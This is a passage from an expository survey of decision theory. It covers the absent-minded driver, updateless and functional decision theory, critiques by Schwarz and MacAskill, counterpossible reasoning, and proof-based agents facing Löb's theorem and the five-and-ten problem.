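Dai's post models the case as a short program, with the two sides of the coin reversed. The program runs once for each side. In one run, the agent's decision procedure determines whether the agent pays, and in the other it appears inside Omega's prediction. The agent picks the output that gives the best average over the two runs. It still averages over both after learning which side came up, because its preferences cover both.

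### The absent-minded driver

Even without a predictor, the plan an agent makes in advance can also differ from what it would choose when the time comes to act. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver in a bar planning his way home. He should leave the highway at the second exit, for a payoff of 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, with a payoff of 0, and if he passes both exits he spends the night at a motel, with a payoff of 1. The exits look alike, and at each one he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

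He can't plan to continue at the first exit and leave at the second, because he can't tell them apart. He can, however, choose a probability $p$ of continuing whenever he reaches an exit. His expected payoff is

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

This is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals 4/3. Always continuing gives 1, and always leaving gives 0.

Now he reaches an exit and reconsiders. Under his plan he gets to the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so he thinks that he is at the first with probability $1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6$. If he adopts a new probability $p$ from here on, he expects

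$$0.6\,(4p - 3p^2) + 0.4\,(4 - 3p)$$

which is highest at $p = 1/3$. He set out intending to leave with probability 1/3, and now he wants to leave with probability 2/3. His preferences haven't changed, and he always knew he would reach an exit. If he looks for a probability that he wouldn't want to revise on the road, he finds only $p = 4/9$, which is worth about 1.19 when judged from the bar.

In the calculation on the road, the driver changes $p$ for both exits but keeps his 0.6 probability of being at the first, even though that probability depends on $p$. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that he could instead treat his choice as affecting only the exit he is at, and assume that he will follow the plan at the other. Leaving now gives an expected payoff of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, because someone who passes the first exit and then follows the plan expects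 2. Since the two are equal, he has no reason to depart from the plan.

Other economists thought this, or something like it, resolves the problem. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agree that the considerations in the bar differ from those on the road, but deny that there is any paradox. *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* attributes the paradox to how the problem is described, and recommends formulating decision problems so that no one faces two indistinguishable choices on the same path. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves found both ways of reasoning on the road intuitive, but neither valid in every case. They still thought that sticking to the best plan was obviously the right rule of behavior.

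An updateless driver gets the right answer without settling any of this. He chooses the $p$ that maximizes $4p - 3p^2$ and follows it, so he never needs a probability for which exit he is at.

### From Gauthier to Dai

The idea predates the term "updateless decision theory". Soares and Fallenstein trace it to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued in 1994 for choosing among policies for a whole course of action. Philosophers then discussed it in a debate about agents that cannot bind themselves to a plan.

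Satan's apple, from a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, was the central example in that debate. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, of size 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and offers them to Eve one after another within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled from Eden and lose 10. Whatever she does with the other pieces, taking the next one leaves her better off. She therefore takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. A plan to take the first hundred pieces and stop would have given her almost 1. Eve learns nothing important along the way, so her trouble comes only from choosing one action at a time.

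Arntzenius and his coauthors did not blame standard decision theory for this, since Eve would have been fine if she could have bound herself. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009) replied that this only means she would have been fine in a different situation. Meacham proposed a rule that recommends the acts an agent would have bound itself to, whether or not it could have done so. The rule scores complete strategies by the agent's initial probabilities and utilities. He later called it cohesive decision theory, and it has evidential and causal versions.

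Meacham also discusses a case in which EDT agents do worse because they receive true information. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. A bet on the Yankees wins 1 dollar or loses 2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins 2 dollars or loses 1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells the agent whether it will win its bet. An EDT agent always bets on the Red Sox, because that bet has the better payoff whether the agent hears that it will win or lose. Over ten games, it expects to lose 7 dollars. Under the evidential version of Meacham's rule, the agent bets on the Yankees whatever it hears and expects to gain 7 dollars.

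Dai's post appeared on the forum LessWrong three months after Meacham's draft. It also treats the choice as setting the output of an algorithm wherever that algorithm runs, an idea that Meacham's rule lacks. Dai's first version kept the prior but chose an output for only one input at a time, so it had the difficulty with the two numbered copies. Dai corrected this in February 2010 by having the agent choose the whole policy.

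### Giving up money with open eyes

An agent that pays Omega after seeing tails knows that it is losing 100 dollars and gets nothing in return. Critics of UDT think this is enough to refute the theory. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* also defends taking both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem.

The philosopher William MacAskill proposed a higher-stakes case called Bomb, which *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* presents in modified form. Someone must take one of two transparent boxes. Taking the right-hand box means spending several hours cleaning up glitter. Omega put a bomb in the left-hand box if it predicted that the person would take the right-hand box on seeing a bomb, and otherwise left it empty. Omega errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The person sees a bomb in the left-hand box.

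A policy of taking the left-hand box even then has a $10^{-24}$ chance of burning the person to death and otherwise does no harm. A policy of taking the right-hand box almost certainly means hours of cleaning. Unless death is more than $10^{24}$ times as bad as the cleaning, UDT recommends the left-hand box, even though the person will burn to death by taking it.

Yudkowsky and Soares, discussing the transparent boxes, reply that an agent inclined to take both will almost never see a full box. They add that if it is rational to commit to an action beforehand, it should be rational to act as if you had already committed. Critics can reject that step, because it may be rational to take a pill that makes you act irrationally when someone threatens you, without that making the later actions rational.

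*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* accepts this distinction. It treats updateless behavior as the result of a general commitment, made as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. The recommendations stay the same, including in Bomb, but the choice to burn to death no longer has to be called rational. This seems to describe well what a programmer wants from an agent that others will predict. It is less helpful to someone who faces the bomb without having made the commitment.

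Appealing to consistency does not settle the matter either. LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* calls CDT and EDT dynamically inconsistent in counterfactual mugging, because agents that follow them would agree beforehand to pay and then refuse. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* objected that an agent can foresee its own refusal and plan around it. Such an agent never breaks a plan, but it would still pay for a way to bind itself before the toss, if it could find one.

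Meacham concedes a different problem with his rule. An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best complete strategy is to go and not drink, so the rule recommends going. Policy selection assumes that the agent will carry out the rest of the policy, and that assumption is safer for a program than for a person.

### Which prior?

UDT needs a set of probabilities from "before" the agent observed anything, but which probabilities these are is not obvious. In counterfactual mugging, let $t$ be the prior probability of tails. Paying is the better policy only if $10{,}000(1 - t)$ exceeds $100t$, so $t$ must be below about 0.99. If programmers build an agent after the toss and include the result in its prior, it refuses to pay. An agent whose prior predates the toss pays, even though the two may have the same utility function and know exactly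 the same things when Omega asks.

The prior also gives weight to possibilities that the agent has since ruled out. Suppose the agent once thought there might be a rival being who gives 10,000 dollars to anyone who would refuse Omega. If the rival seemed more than about half as likely as Omega, refusing is the better policy, even after the agent has met Omega and learned that there is no rival.

Meacham lists several candidates for the prior: the probabilities the agent actually started with, those it should have had with no evidence, or the initial probabilities of an ideal agent in its position. The agent's actual starting probabilities may be an accident of how someone built or raised it. The other two candidates avoid this problem only if there is a fact about what one should believe without evidence, which many Bayesians deny.

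Some criticism of UDT goes too far by portraying an updateless agent as afraid to learn. Yudkowsky rejected this picture in a reply to *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. In his view, learning means reacting to new information as one's past self would have wanted. The post's author agreed, but answered that agents with different priors will disagree about when an action should depend on new information. He added that an agent has to decide this before it has the information, so it can't use a rule that is independent of its beliefs.

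### Who commits first

The choice of prior matters most when updateless agents bargain with each other. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose each gets 2 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. A driver who sees that the other will go straight does best to swerve, so an opponent who can predict this will commit to going straight. But if each driver believes beforehand that the other would swerve, both may adopt the policy of going straight whatever they learn, and they crash.

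Researchers call this a commitment race. It also affects the blackmail case, where refusing works because the researcher responds to the agent's policy. Suppose a fraction $c$ of possible blackmailers would release the virus whatever they predicted, and the rest threaten only agents that would pay. Refusing then costs $150c$ million on average and paying costs 100 million, so refusing is better only if $c$ is below two-thirds. An agent whose prior estimate of $c$ is too low will refuse and lose 150 million each time it meets a blackmailer who committed first.

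*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* gives a reason to doubt that very capable agents would avoid such losses. Greater ability helps with a task of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go, but not with beating a copy of oneself. Bargaining may be more like playing against a copy, since agents that get better at reaching agreements also get better at gaining an advantage from them. Nobody has shown which effect would be larger.

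*Open-minded updatelessness* proposes a partial remedy for agents that commit before they have thought of everything. An open-minded agent still ignores evidence about which of its hypotheses is true when it chooses a policy, but it revises its prior and reconsiders its commitments when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered. For example, an agent that had never imagined a blackmailer who ignores predictions could change its policy on first thinking of one. However, opponents may learn to exploit this willingness to reconsider. A defender of the proposal replied that the same rule can recommend that the agent stop revising if it has specific reasons to expect such exploitation.

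## Functional decision theory: choosing the output of an algorithm

Suppose two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, are both working out 6288 + 1048. If the one in Paris shows 7336, the one in Tokyo almost certainly does too, although neither affects the other. The agreement doesn't depend on any history the calculators share, since aliens who had discovered arithmetic for themselves would also build calculators that show 7336 for this sum. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence, meaning that two processes compute the same function, so neither output could differ alone. Two calculators that both happen to be pink don't depend on each other for their colour in this way, because choosing a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

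In functional decision theory (FDT), an agent's decision is the output of a function. Other things may compute the same function, such as an exact copy of the agent or a predictor's model of it. Under FDT, the agent should choose as if it were setting the output in all of these places at once.

### One node for the decision

FDT evaluates an action by

$$V_{\text{FDT}}(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid do(f(x) = a))\,U(o)$$

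Here $f$ is the agent's decision function and $x$ is its input, which includes the agent's beliefs and observations. The operator $do$ works as it does in CDT, but on a different node. A CDT agent sets the node for its physical act. An FDT agent sets the node for the output of $f$, which has arrows to everything that computes or models $f$. Its graph for Newcomb's problem is

$$\text{payoff} \leftarrow \text{act} \leftarrow f(x) \rightarrow \text{prediction} \rightarrow \text{box 2} \rightarrow \text{payoff}$$

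where the payoff at the two ends is a single node.

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. The agent first supposes that $f(x)$ is "one box" and follows the arrows. In this case it takes one box and the predictor has probably foreseen this, so box 2 is full with probability 0.99 and the expected payoff is 990,000 dollars. The agent then supposes that $f(x)$ is "both boxes". Box 2 is now full with probability 0.01, and the expected payoff is 11,000 dollars. The first payoff is higher, so the agent takes one box.

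A CDT agent changes only the act and holds the prediction fixed. An EDT agent gets the same two figures as an FDT agent, but it does so by conditioning on the act, which preserves all correlations, whatever their source.

An FDT agent that has been through this reasoning still takes only box 2, even though it is nearly certain that the box is full. It evaluates taking both boxes by supposing that its function gives that output, and under this supposition the predictor would have foreseen the choice and left box 2 empty. The agent need not believe that anything travels back in time.

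FDT differs from EDT when a correlation has nothing to do with the agent's function. In the smoking lesion case, the lesion does not model Susan's decision, so no arrow runs from $f(x)$ to the lesion, and FDT recommends smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares defend treating this case differently from Newcomb's problem by considering what a CDT agent would commit to in advance. Before the prediction, the agent would bind itself to take one box, but it would not bind itself to avoid smoking, because that would do nothing for its health. So even by CDT's standards, the predictor and the lesion differ in a way that matters to the decision.

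The theories differ more sharply in XOR blackmail, the case of the share-trading agent and the message about a scandal. In FDT's graph, the agent's output for that message affects the researcher's prediction, and so whether the message arrives, but not whether there is a scandal. Even after receiving the message, the FDT agent therefore compares the expected losses from before it arrived, which were $100.2 million for paying and $0.6 million for refusing. It refuses, whereas an EDT agent pays.

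CDT also recommends refusing, but it uses a different hypothetical to evaluate paying. Suppose the agent refuses and the scandal is real. In CDT's hypothetical, the agent still receives the message but pays, losing 100 million on top of the 150 million that the scandal costs. This could happen only if a perfect predictor had made a mistake. Under FDT, if the agent were to pay in response to the message, the message would never have come, and the agent would have lost 150 million anyway.

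### Actions, policies and updateless decision theory

An observation changes which node an FDT agent sets, but the agent does not condition on it. In the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, $f(\text{full})$ and $f(\text{empty})$ are separate nodes, and an agent that sees two full boxes sets $f(\text{full})$. If the agent would take both boxes when box 2 is empty, the output "one box" has an expected payoff of 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010 dollars, and "both boxes" has an expected payoff of 11,000 dollars. The agent therefore takes only box 2 and leaves the 1,000 dollars, even though it can see that box 2 contains the million.

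The formula therefore uses the probabilities from before the observation, as UDT does. But it sets one output at a time, so it has the same trouble with the two numbered copies as Dai's first version of UDT. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that sets the whole function, which means choosing a policy. As far as they can tell, the difference between the versions matters only in problems with several agents. The policy version amounts to UDT with $P_\pi(o)$ read as the probability of $o$ when one intervenes on the agent's function. In a comment on MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), Demski calls FDT an umbrella term that was vague partly by design, and recommends UDT as a more concrete illustration of the main points.

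### When the best act is causally dominated

Two-boxers and one-boxers have disagreed for so long that another appeal to Newcomb's problem is unlikely to change anyone's mind. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) looked for cases with less disputed answers. In one of them, Death has perfectly predicted where a traveller will be tomorrow and is going there. She can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay 1,001 dollars to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth 1,000 dollars to her. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk with the gods, which is worth 1,501 dollars to her.

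| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Climbing pays less than either city in all three columns, so every standard version of CDT rules it out. The traveller then dies in one of the cities with a payoff of 0, while anyone who climbs gets 500. FDT recommends climbing because the output of the traveller's decision function determines both where she goes and where Death goes. EDT also recommends climbing, so the case counts against CDT without favouring FDT over EDT. Levinstein and Soares rely on XOR blackmail to argue for FDT over EDT.

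A two-boxer can reply that if Death is in Aleppo, climbing would have brought −1, so the 500 was no more available than the million was in Newcomb's problem. Climbing and taking one box are both dominated acts, so the two cases have the same structure. The new case probably does make this reply harder to give, because the traveller knows she will die in either city and still won't climb.

Levinstein and Soares also discuss a case that seems to count against FDT. A citizen is deciding whether to shoot a despot. One person in five has a brain lesion that steadies the nerves but makes the hands shake. Eight in ten people with the lesion shoot and always miss, while one in ten people without it shoot and always hit. A miss is worth −30, a hit is worth 10, and not shooting is worth 0. Two-thirds of those who shoot have the lesion, so shooters average about −17.

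A lesion can't change what a fixed function outputs for a given input. Levinstein and Soares infer that it must affect behavior some other way, for instance by making some people shoot or hold back regardless of the function's output. When the function does control the act, the chance of a lesion is still 20%, so shooting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, and FDT recommends it. Levinstein and Soares grant that people who shoot may do worse on average, but attribute this to factors outside FDT's control. That may be right, but Lewis explained why two-boxers end up poorer in much the same way. The case also shows how much FDT's recommendation depends on how the graph is drawn.

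### Should the fortunes of a type of agent decide what to do?

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and published his report in 2018 as *On Functional Decision Theory*. Among other things, he argues against the premise that an act is right if agents disposed to do it fare well. Suppose a secret would cost someone a million dollars if it came out, and a blackmailer wants one dollar to keep it. FDT recommends refusing if the blackmailer can predict people's responses well enough to threaten fewer than one in a million of those who would refuse. Schwarz thinks that someone who has received the threat should obviously pay, because they can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

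People who follow CDT do better among those who have already received the threat, but people who follow FDT may do better over a lifetime because they receive fewer threats. Schwarz accepts that an engineer might care about the lifetime measure when designing an agent. But the engineer could also build a CDT agent with enough pride to prefer ruin to submission, or one that cares what happens to its twin. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) compares these disputes to the old dispute about paying blackmailers, and argues that predictions about what an agent would do turn decision theory into something close to game theory. This explains why refusing can look irrational once the threat has arrived, but Schwarz can accept the explanation and still hold that paying is rational at that point.

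Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim that FDT performs better to "fair" problems, in which the agent has accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem, not on the theory that produced it. They concede that they can't define fairness precisely. For example, a game might punish anyone who acts the same way as a copy of a certain FDT agent. The outcome depends only on behaviour, yet that FDT agent always loses and others may win.

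Schwarz also disputes that an agent should suppose a change in what FDT recommends to everyone, rather than only in its own disposition. In his example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than never have existed. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Say that a childless life is worth 100 to him, a miserable one 10 and not existing 0. If he is more than 90% sure that his father's decision came from the same function as his own, FDT tells him to have children, even though he already exists.

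Readers objected that the father can't have faced the same choice as the son unless the grandfather did too, and so on back forever. Schwarz answered that the son only needs reason to believe that the choice was the same. That belief is enough to produce the strange recommendation. It is less clear that the son's beliefs are accurate in this case, as Yudkowsky and Soares require.

### Bombs, nationalities and sharp boundaries

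MacAskill starts from a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent that is certain what each option would bring should take the one that brings the most. FDT violates this principle in Bomb by recommending the box with the visible bomb. MacAskill is attacking the premise that an agent should keep judging its options by the probabilities it had before looking, so his objection applies equally to UDT. Demski replied that someone who complains about the bomb is like a gambler who complains after losing a bet at excellent odds. The comparison is imperfect because the person facing the bomb can still take the other box, whereas a gambler who has lost can't withdraw the bet.

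MacAskill also disputes the premise that subjunctive dependence explains why one should take one box. Most ways of predicting a choice don't involve running the chooser's algorithm. For example, a predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. On the natural reading, FDT then recommends taking both boxes, so it won't satisfy anyone who favoured one-boxing because one-boxers end up richer.

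Levinstein and Soares accept this consequence. In their example, 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour, so a blue-eyed FDT agent also takes both. Neal reached the same conclusion about predictors that sort people into categories. The objection considerably narrows the range of cases in which FDT differs from CDT, but it does not refute FDT.

MacAskill then objects to the sharp line FDT draws between predictors and mere correlations. Suppose a gene makes people take one box and also, by some blind process, puts money in box 2. FDT treats this like the smoking lesion and recommends taking both boxes. If someone instead inspects the gene and fills the box accordingly, FDT presumably recommends taking one. We can imagine a series of cases between these two, in which whatever fills the box becomes slightly more sophisticated each time. Somewhere in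 the series, a tiny physical change reverses FDT's recommendation. Demski answered that any theory that maximizes expected utility changes its recommendation suddenly when one option overtakes another. This answer works if dependence comes in degrees, so that the value of taking one box rises gradually along the series. But if dependence is all or nothing, the value itself jumps by nearly a million dollars.

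### Supposing what is mathematically false

If $f(x)$ is "one box", then it is mathematically impossible for $f(x)$ to be "both boxes". Philosophers call a conditional that begins with an impossible supposition a counterpossible. Schwarz disputes the premise that such suppositions have definite consequences. In ordinary mathematical reasoning, everything follows from a contradiction, so if FDT recommended both boxes, box 2 would be both empty and full. An agent that avoided this problem might still end up with incoherent probabilities, because it would be certain of the axioms of arithmetic while denying something that follows from them. It would also have to know what to hold fixed, such as FDT's recommendations in other problems.

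Yudkowsky and Soares regard the lack of a satisfactory account of reasoning about impossible hypotheticals as FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be impossible. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a mathematician usually doesn't know that the conjecture is false, while an agent with its own source code might know what it will do.

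In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek disputes a premise that both sides had mostly shared, that FDT needs counterpossibles. Kocurek favours CDT but offers FDT a partial defence. The phrase "my decision algorithm" can refer to different algorithms in different possible worlds, just as "the president" can refer to different people. If it does, then "if my algorithm were to output 'both boxes'" supposes only that the agent had a different algorithm, which is possible. The supposition becomes impossible if the agent is certain which function it runs and keeps that certainty while supposing a different output. Hardly any human is in this position, but an artificial agent that can read its own code might be, and Soares and Fallenstein had such agents in mind from the start.

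Kocurek argues that the problem is solvable for those agents. Philosophers have several accounts of counterpossibles, one of which treats an impossible supposition as a change in what the words mean. The agent explores interpretations under which "$f(x)$ is 'both boxes'" is true, while the theorist who assigns the probabilities uses ordinary logic. This answers Schwarz's worry about incoherence but leaves open which interpretations are reasonable, so an agent cannot yet use it to work out what is in box 2.

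Yudkowsky and Soares considered asking what would happen if the agent used a different function. They concluded that this gains nothing, because the agent would have to suppose that everything modelling its actual function had changed too for the prediction to match the act. Their conclusion seems too pessimistic about predictors, since a predictor that scans the agent would have scanned a different algorithm if the agent had had one. But it seems right about twins that share no history. If two teams independently wrote equivalent programs, supposing that one program were different gives no reason to think the other would be.

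### Near-copies and translations

In a variant of the twin prisoner's dilemma, the opponent matches the agent's action 80% of the time, whichever action the agent takes. The payoffs are the same as before: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. EDT recommends cooperating based on these numbers alone, because cooperation has an expected payoff of 1.6 and defection 1.4. FDT's recommendation also depends on why the actions match 80% of the time.

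If the opponent runs the agent's own function on faulty hardware that reverses one output in five, setting $f(x)$ gives 1.6 and 1.4 again, and FDT recommends cooperation. If the two merely have similar habits because they grew up in the same place, setting $f(x)$ leaves the opponent's action alone, and FDT recommends defection. For a mixed case, let $s$ be the probability that the opponent computes $f$, and let $c$ be the probability that it cooperates if it doesn't. Then

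$$V_{\text{FDT}}(\text{cooperate}) = 2s + (1-s)\,2c$$

$$V_{\text{FDT}}(\text{defect}) = s + (1-s)(2c+1)$$

and cooperation is better only if $s$ is above one half. An 80% match could arise with $s$ = 0.6, if the remaining opponents match half the time. It could also arise with $s$ = 0.4, if the remaining opponents match two-thirds of the time out of shared habit. The agent should cooperate if $s$ is 0.6 and defect if it is 0.4, and a record of matches alone can't tell it which.

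This calculation assumes that each opponent either computes $f$ or doesn't. Levinstein and Soares think that the output of a decent approximation of $f$ should also vary with the agent's, but they admit that no theory of similarity between algorithms exists. Suppose an opponent's function agrees with $f$ on 80% of problems. It still gives only one output on this problem, and we can't tell from the rate of agreement whether that output would change if $f(x)$ did.

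Programs with different code can compute the same function, as calculators of different designs do when they add. In mathematics, a function is a pairing of inputs with outputs, so translating a program into another language doesn't change the function it computes. But this definition treats too many programs as equivalent. Suppose an agent would in fact cooperate in every game it could face. It then computes the same function as a one-line program that prints "cooperate" whatever its input. If the agent supposes that both outputs change together, it cooperates with the one-line program and gets 2, when it could have defected and got 3. Requiring identical code would exclude the one-line program, but also a faithful translation of the agent, so the right notion must lie somewhere in between. Kocurek notes that a finer notion of algorithm may be needed for some purposes, but sets the matter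 aside.

MacAskill rejects the premise that there is an objective fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly where an ordinary one would not. Whether the two run the same algorithm depends on what the foreign calculator's users mean by the sign. This example alone is a weak objection to functional decision theory, because anyone who knows how both calculators work can infer one display from the other under either interpretation. His more serious objection is that, on almost all accounts of physical computation, a process runs very many algorithms at once. If some part of the US economy happened to mirror the agent's function, supposing that the function had a different output would also mean supposing that the economy was different.

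Demski replied that anyone who thinks minds are computations needs facts of this kind too, for instance to say which organisms are suffering. His reply gives a reason to look for an account of sameness but doesn't supply one. Yudkowsky and Soares call discovering subjunctive dependencies perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Pearl showed how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has a comparable method for the arrows that leave $f(x)$. One way to avoid needing the graph is to give an agent its own source code and let it prove what would follow from each output.

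## Agents that reason by proof about their own actions

An agent that has its own source code and a program describing its world does not need the graph, because that program already contains whatever depends on the agent's decision, such as a twin or a predictor. The agent can reason about what follows mathematically from the statement that its code gives a certain output. Vladimir Slepnev published a precise model of this idea in 2011, and researchers call the approach proof-based UDT.

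### The algorithm

The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. One can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so a claim about what a program outputs becomes a claim of arithmetic. Let $A()$ be the policy that the agent's program outputs, and let $E()$ be the outcome that the world's program computes. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, the algorithm works as follows:

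1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Take the best outcome $o$ and go through the available policies. For each policy $\pi$, check whether PA proves $A() = \pi \rightarrow E() = o$.
3. Return the first policy that passes. If none does, repeat step 2 with the next outcome.
4. If no policy passes for any outcome, return the first policy on the list.

No computer could run this procedure, because step 2 needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that always correctly determines whether a proof exists.

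*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) applies it to the twin prisoner's dilemma. The best outcome is 3, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. There is no proof that either action leads to 3, because the twin would make the same choice. For the next best outcome, 2, PA proves that the agent gets it if its program outputs "cooperate", so the agent cooperates. The agent doesn't need to be told which part of the world is its twin, because the proof accounts for the twin's behavior, even if the twin's code is in another programming language.

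The algorithm also handles the blackmailer who predicts the agent's action from an older copy of its code, a case in which a causal version of UDT pays. The outcomes are 0, −100 and −150 million dollars. There is a proof that refusing leads to 0, because the copy the blackmailer studies would also refuse. There is no such proof for paying, because an agent that pays gets blackmailed, so the agent refuses.

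All this requires a program that can refer to its own code. A finite program can do this with a trick called quining. For example, anyone who follows this instruction prints the whole instruction: Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:". A program can likewise contain a template of itself and rebuild its full code from it. Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that this is always possible.

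### A false statement implies everything

In logic, "$P \rightarrow Q$" is false only if $P$ is true and $Q$ is false. A false $P$ therefore implies every $Q$, which logicians call the principle of explosion.

Suppose the outcome is 3 for the output "High", 2 for "Med" and 1 for "Low", and we ask the algorithm which output would be best for a program that always returns "Low". PA proves that this program never returns "Med", so it also proves that if the program returns "Med", the outcome is 3. If the algorithm checks "Med" before "High", it recommends "Med", although the outcome would have been 2. If it checks "High" first, it gives the right answer, but only by luck, since an equally vacuous proof was available for "Med".

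The same thing can happen with any program whose output is provable in PA, including one that deliberates at length. The problem therefore remains even if one might object that a constant program makes no choice, so there is nothing to recommend to it. Soares and Fallenstein themselves wonder whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

### Löb's theorem

An agent might seem safe from this trap as long as it hasn't yet decided, but a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 shows otherwise. Write $\Box\varphi$ for the arithmetical statement that PA proves $\varphi$, and $PA \vdash \varphi$ for our own claim, made from outside, that such a proof exists. Löb's theorem is:

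$$\text{if } PA \vdash (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } PA \vdash \varphi$$

Anyone who trusts PA believes that if PA proves a statement $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$" only when it can already prove $\varphi$. When $\varphi$ is "0 = 1", this conditional amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. PA therefore can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

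The short proof of Löb's theorem relies on three properties of provability, which *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) lists. First, if PA proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable. Second, PA proves that if an implication and its first half are provable, so is the second half. Third, PA proves the first property about itself, which is written $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \Box\Box\varphi$.

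A trick like quining gives a statement $\psi$ that is equivalent to "$\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi$". If $\psi$ is provable, then so are $\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi$ and $\Box\psi$, and therefore so is $\varphi$. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves $\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box\varphi$. By assumption, PA also proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, so it proves $\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi$, which is equivalent to $\psi$. Since PA proves $\psi$, it also proves $\Box\psi$, and from $\Box\psi$ and $\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi$ it proves $\varphi$.

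### The five-and-ten problem

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how an agent that knows its own code and the world's can take five dollars when it could have taken ten, even though it prefers more money.

Suppose that for each action the agent tries the possible amounts in a fixed order, starting with 5 for taking five and 0 for taking ten. It keeps the first amount it can prove the action would bring, then takes the action with the larger amount. Let $F$ be the statement "the agent takes five".

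1. PA proves "if the agent takes five, it gets 5" from the world's code. The agent tries this amount first, so it keeps 5 for taking five.
2. Suppose PA proves $F$.
3. Then PA also proves that the agent does not take ten, since it takes only one of the two.
4. By explosion, PA proves "if the agent takes ten, it gets 0".
5. The agent tries 0 first for taking ten, so it keeps 0.
6. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes five, so $F$ is true.
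7. Lines 2 to 6 use only the agent's code and simple facts about proofs, so PA can prove the result, $\Box F \rightarrow F$.
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves $F$. What PA proves is true, so the agent takes five.

The agent's logic is correct, but it is a mistake to use a material implication to work out what would happen if the agent took ten. "If the agent takes ten, it gets 0" is true as a material implication simply because the agent doesn't take ten.

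The same argument can't show that the agent takes ten. It would have to establish that the agent still assigns a value of 10 to taking ten, and therefore that no proof exists of "if the agent takes ten, it gets 0". If PA proved that the agent takes ten, also proving the quoted statement would make it inconsistent. PA can't rule this out because it can't prove its own consistency.

An absurd prediction about an action can be harmless. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes someone who is sure to take the ten dollars and thinks they would have to be blind to take the five. This prediction makes taking the five look bad, so the person still takes the ten. In the five-and-ten problem, the absurd prediction is harmful because it makes the better action look bad.

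### Search order and the chicken rule

Line 5 depends on the amount that the agent tries first. Benson-Tilsen proves that nothing else about the search order matters for agents of this kind when the payoff depends only on the action taken. If the agent can prove a false amount for some action, PA can also prove that the agent doesn't take that action. But then every amount is provable for that action, including the one the agent tries first. So for each action, the agent keeps either the true amount or the first one on its list.

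One remedy is to have the agent first search for proofs that each action pays a million dollars, which is more than either pays. PA could prove "if the agent takes ten, it gets a million" only if it also proved that the agent does not take ten, and the same holds for five. If the agent found such a proof for either action, it would take an action that PA had proved it does not take. Since PA proves only truths, the agent finds no such proofs, so it keeps the values 5 and 10 and takes ten.

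An agent that knows only the available actions and the possible outcomes can guarantee the best result only by trying the best possible outcome first for every action. Another order may still work in a particular case.

The proof-based UDT algorithm has this order built in, so it can go wrong about a constant program, but it works when applied to its own code. If PA proved that the algorithm doesn't return some policy, it would also prove that returning this policy leads to the best outcome. The algorithm would then have to return either that policy, which is impossible, or another policy for which it had proved the best outcome, in which case it really gets that outcome.

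Vladimir Nesov's remedy, known as "playing chicken with the universe," is more direct. The agent first checks whether PA proves that the agent will not take some action, and if so, it immediately takes that action. If PA is sound, the agent never has to apply this rule, but the rule ensures that the agent can't prove in advance what it won't do.

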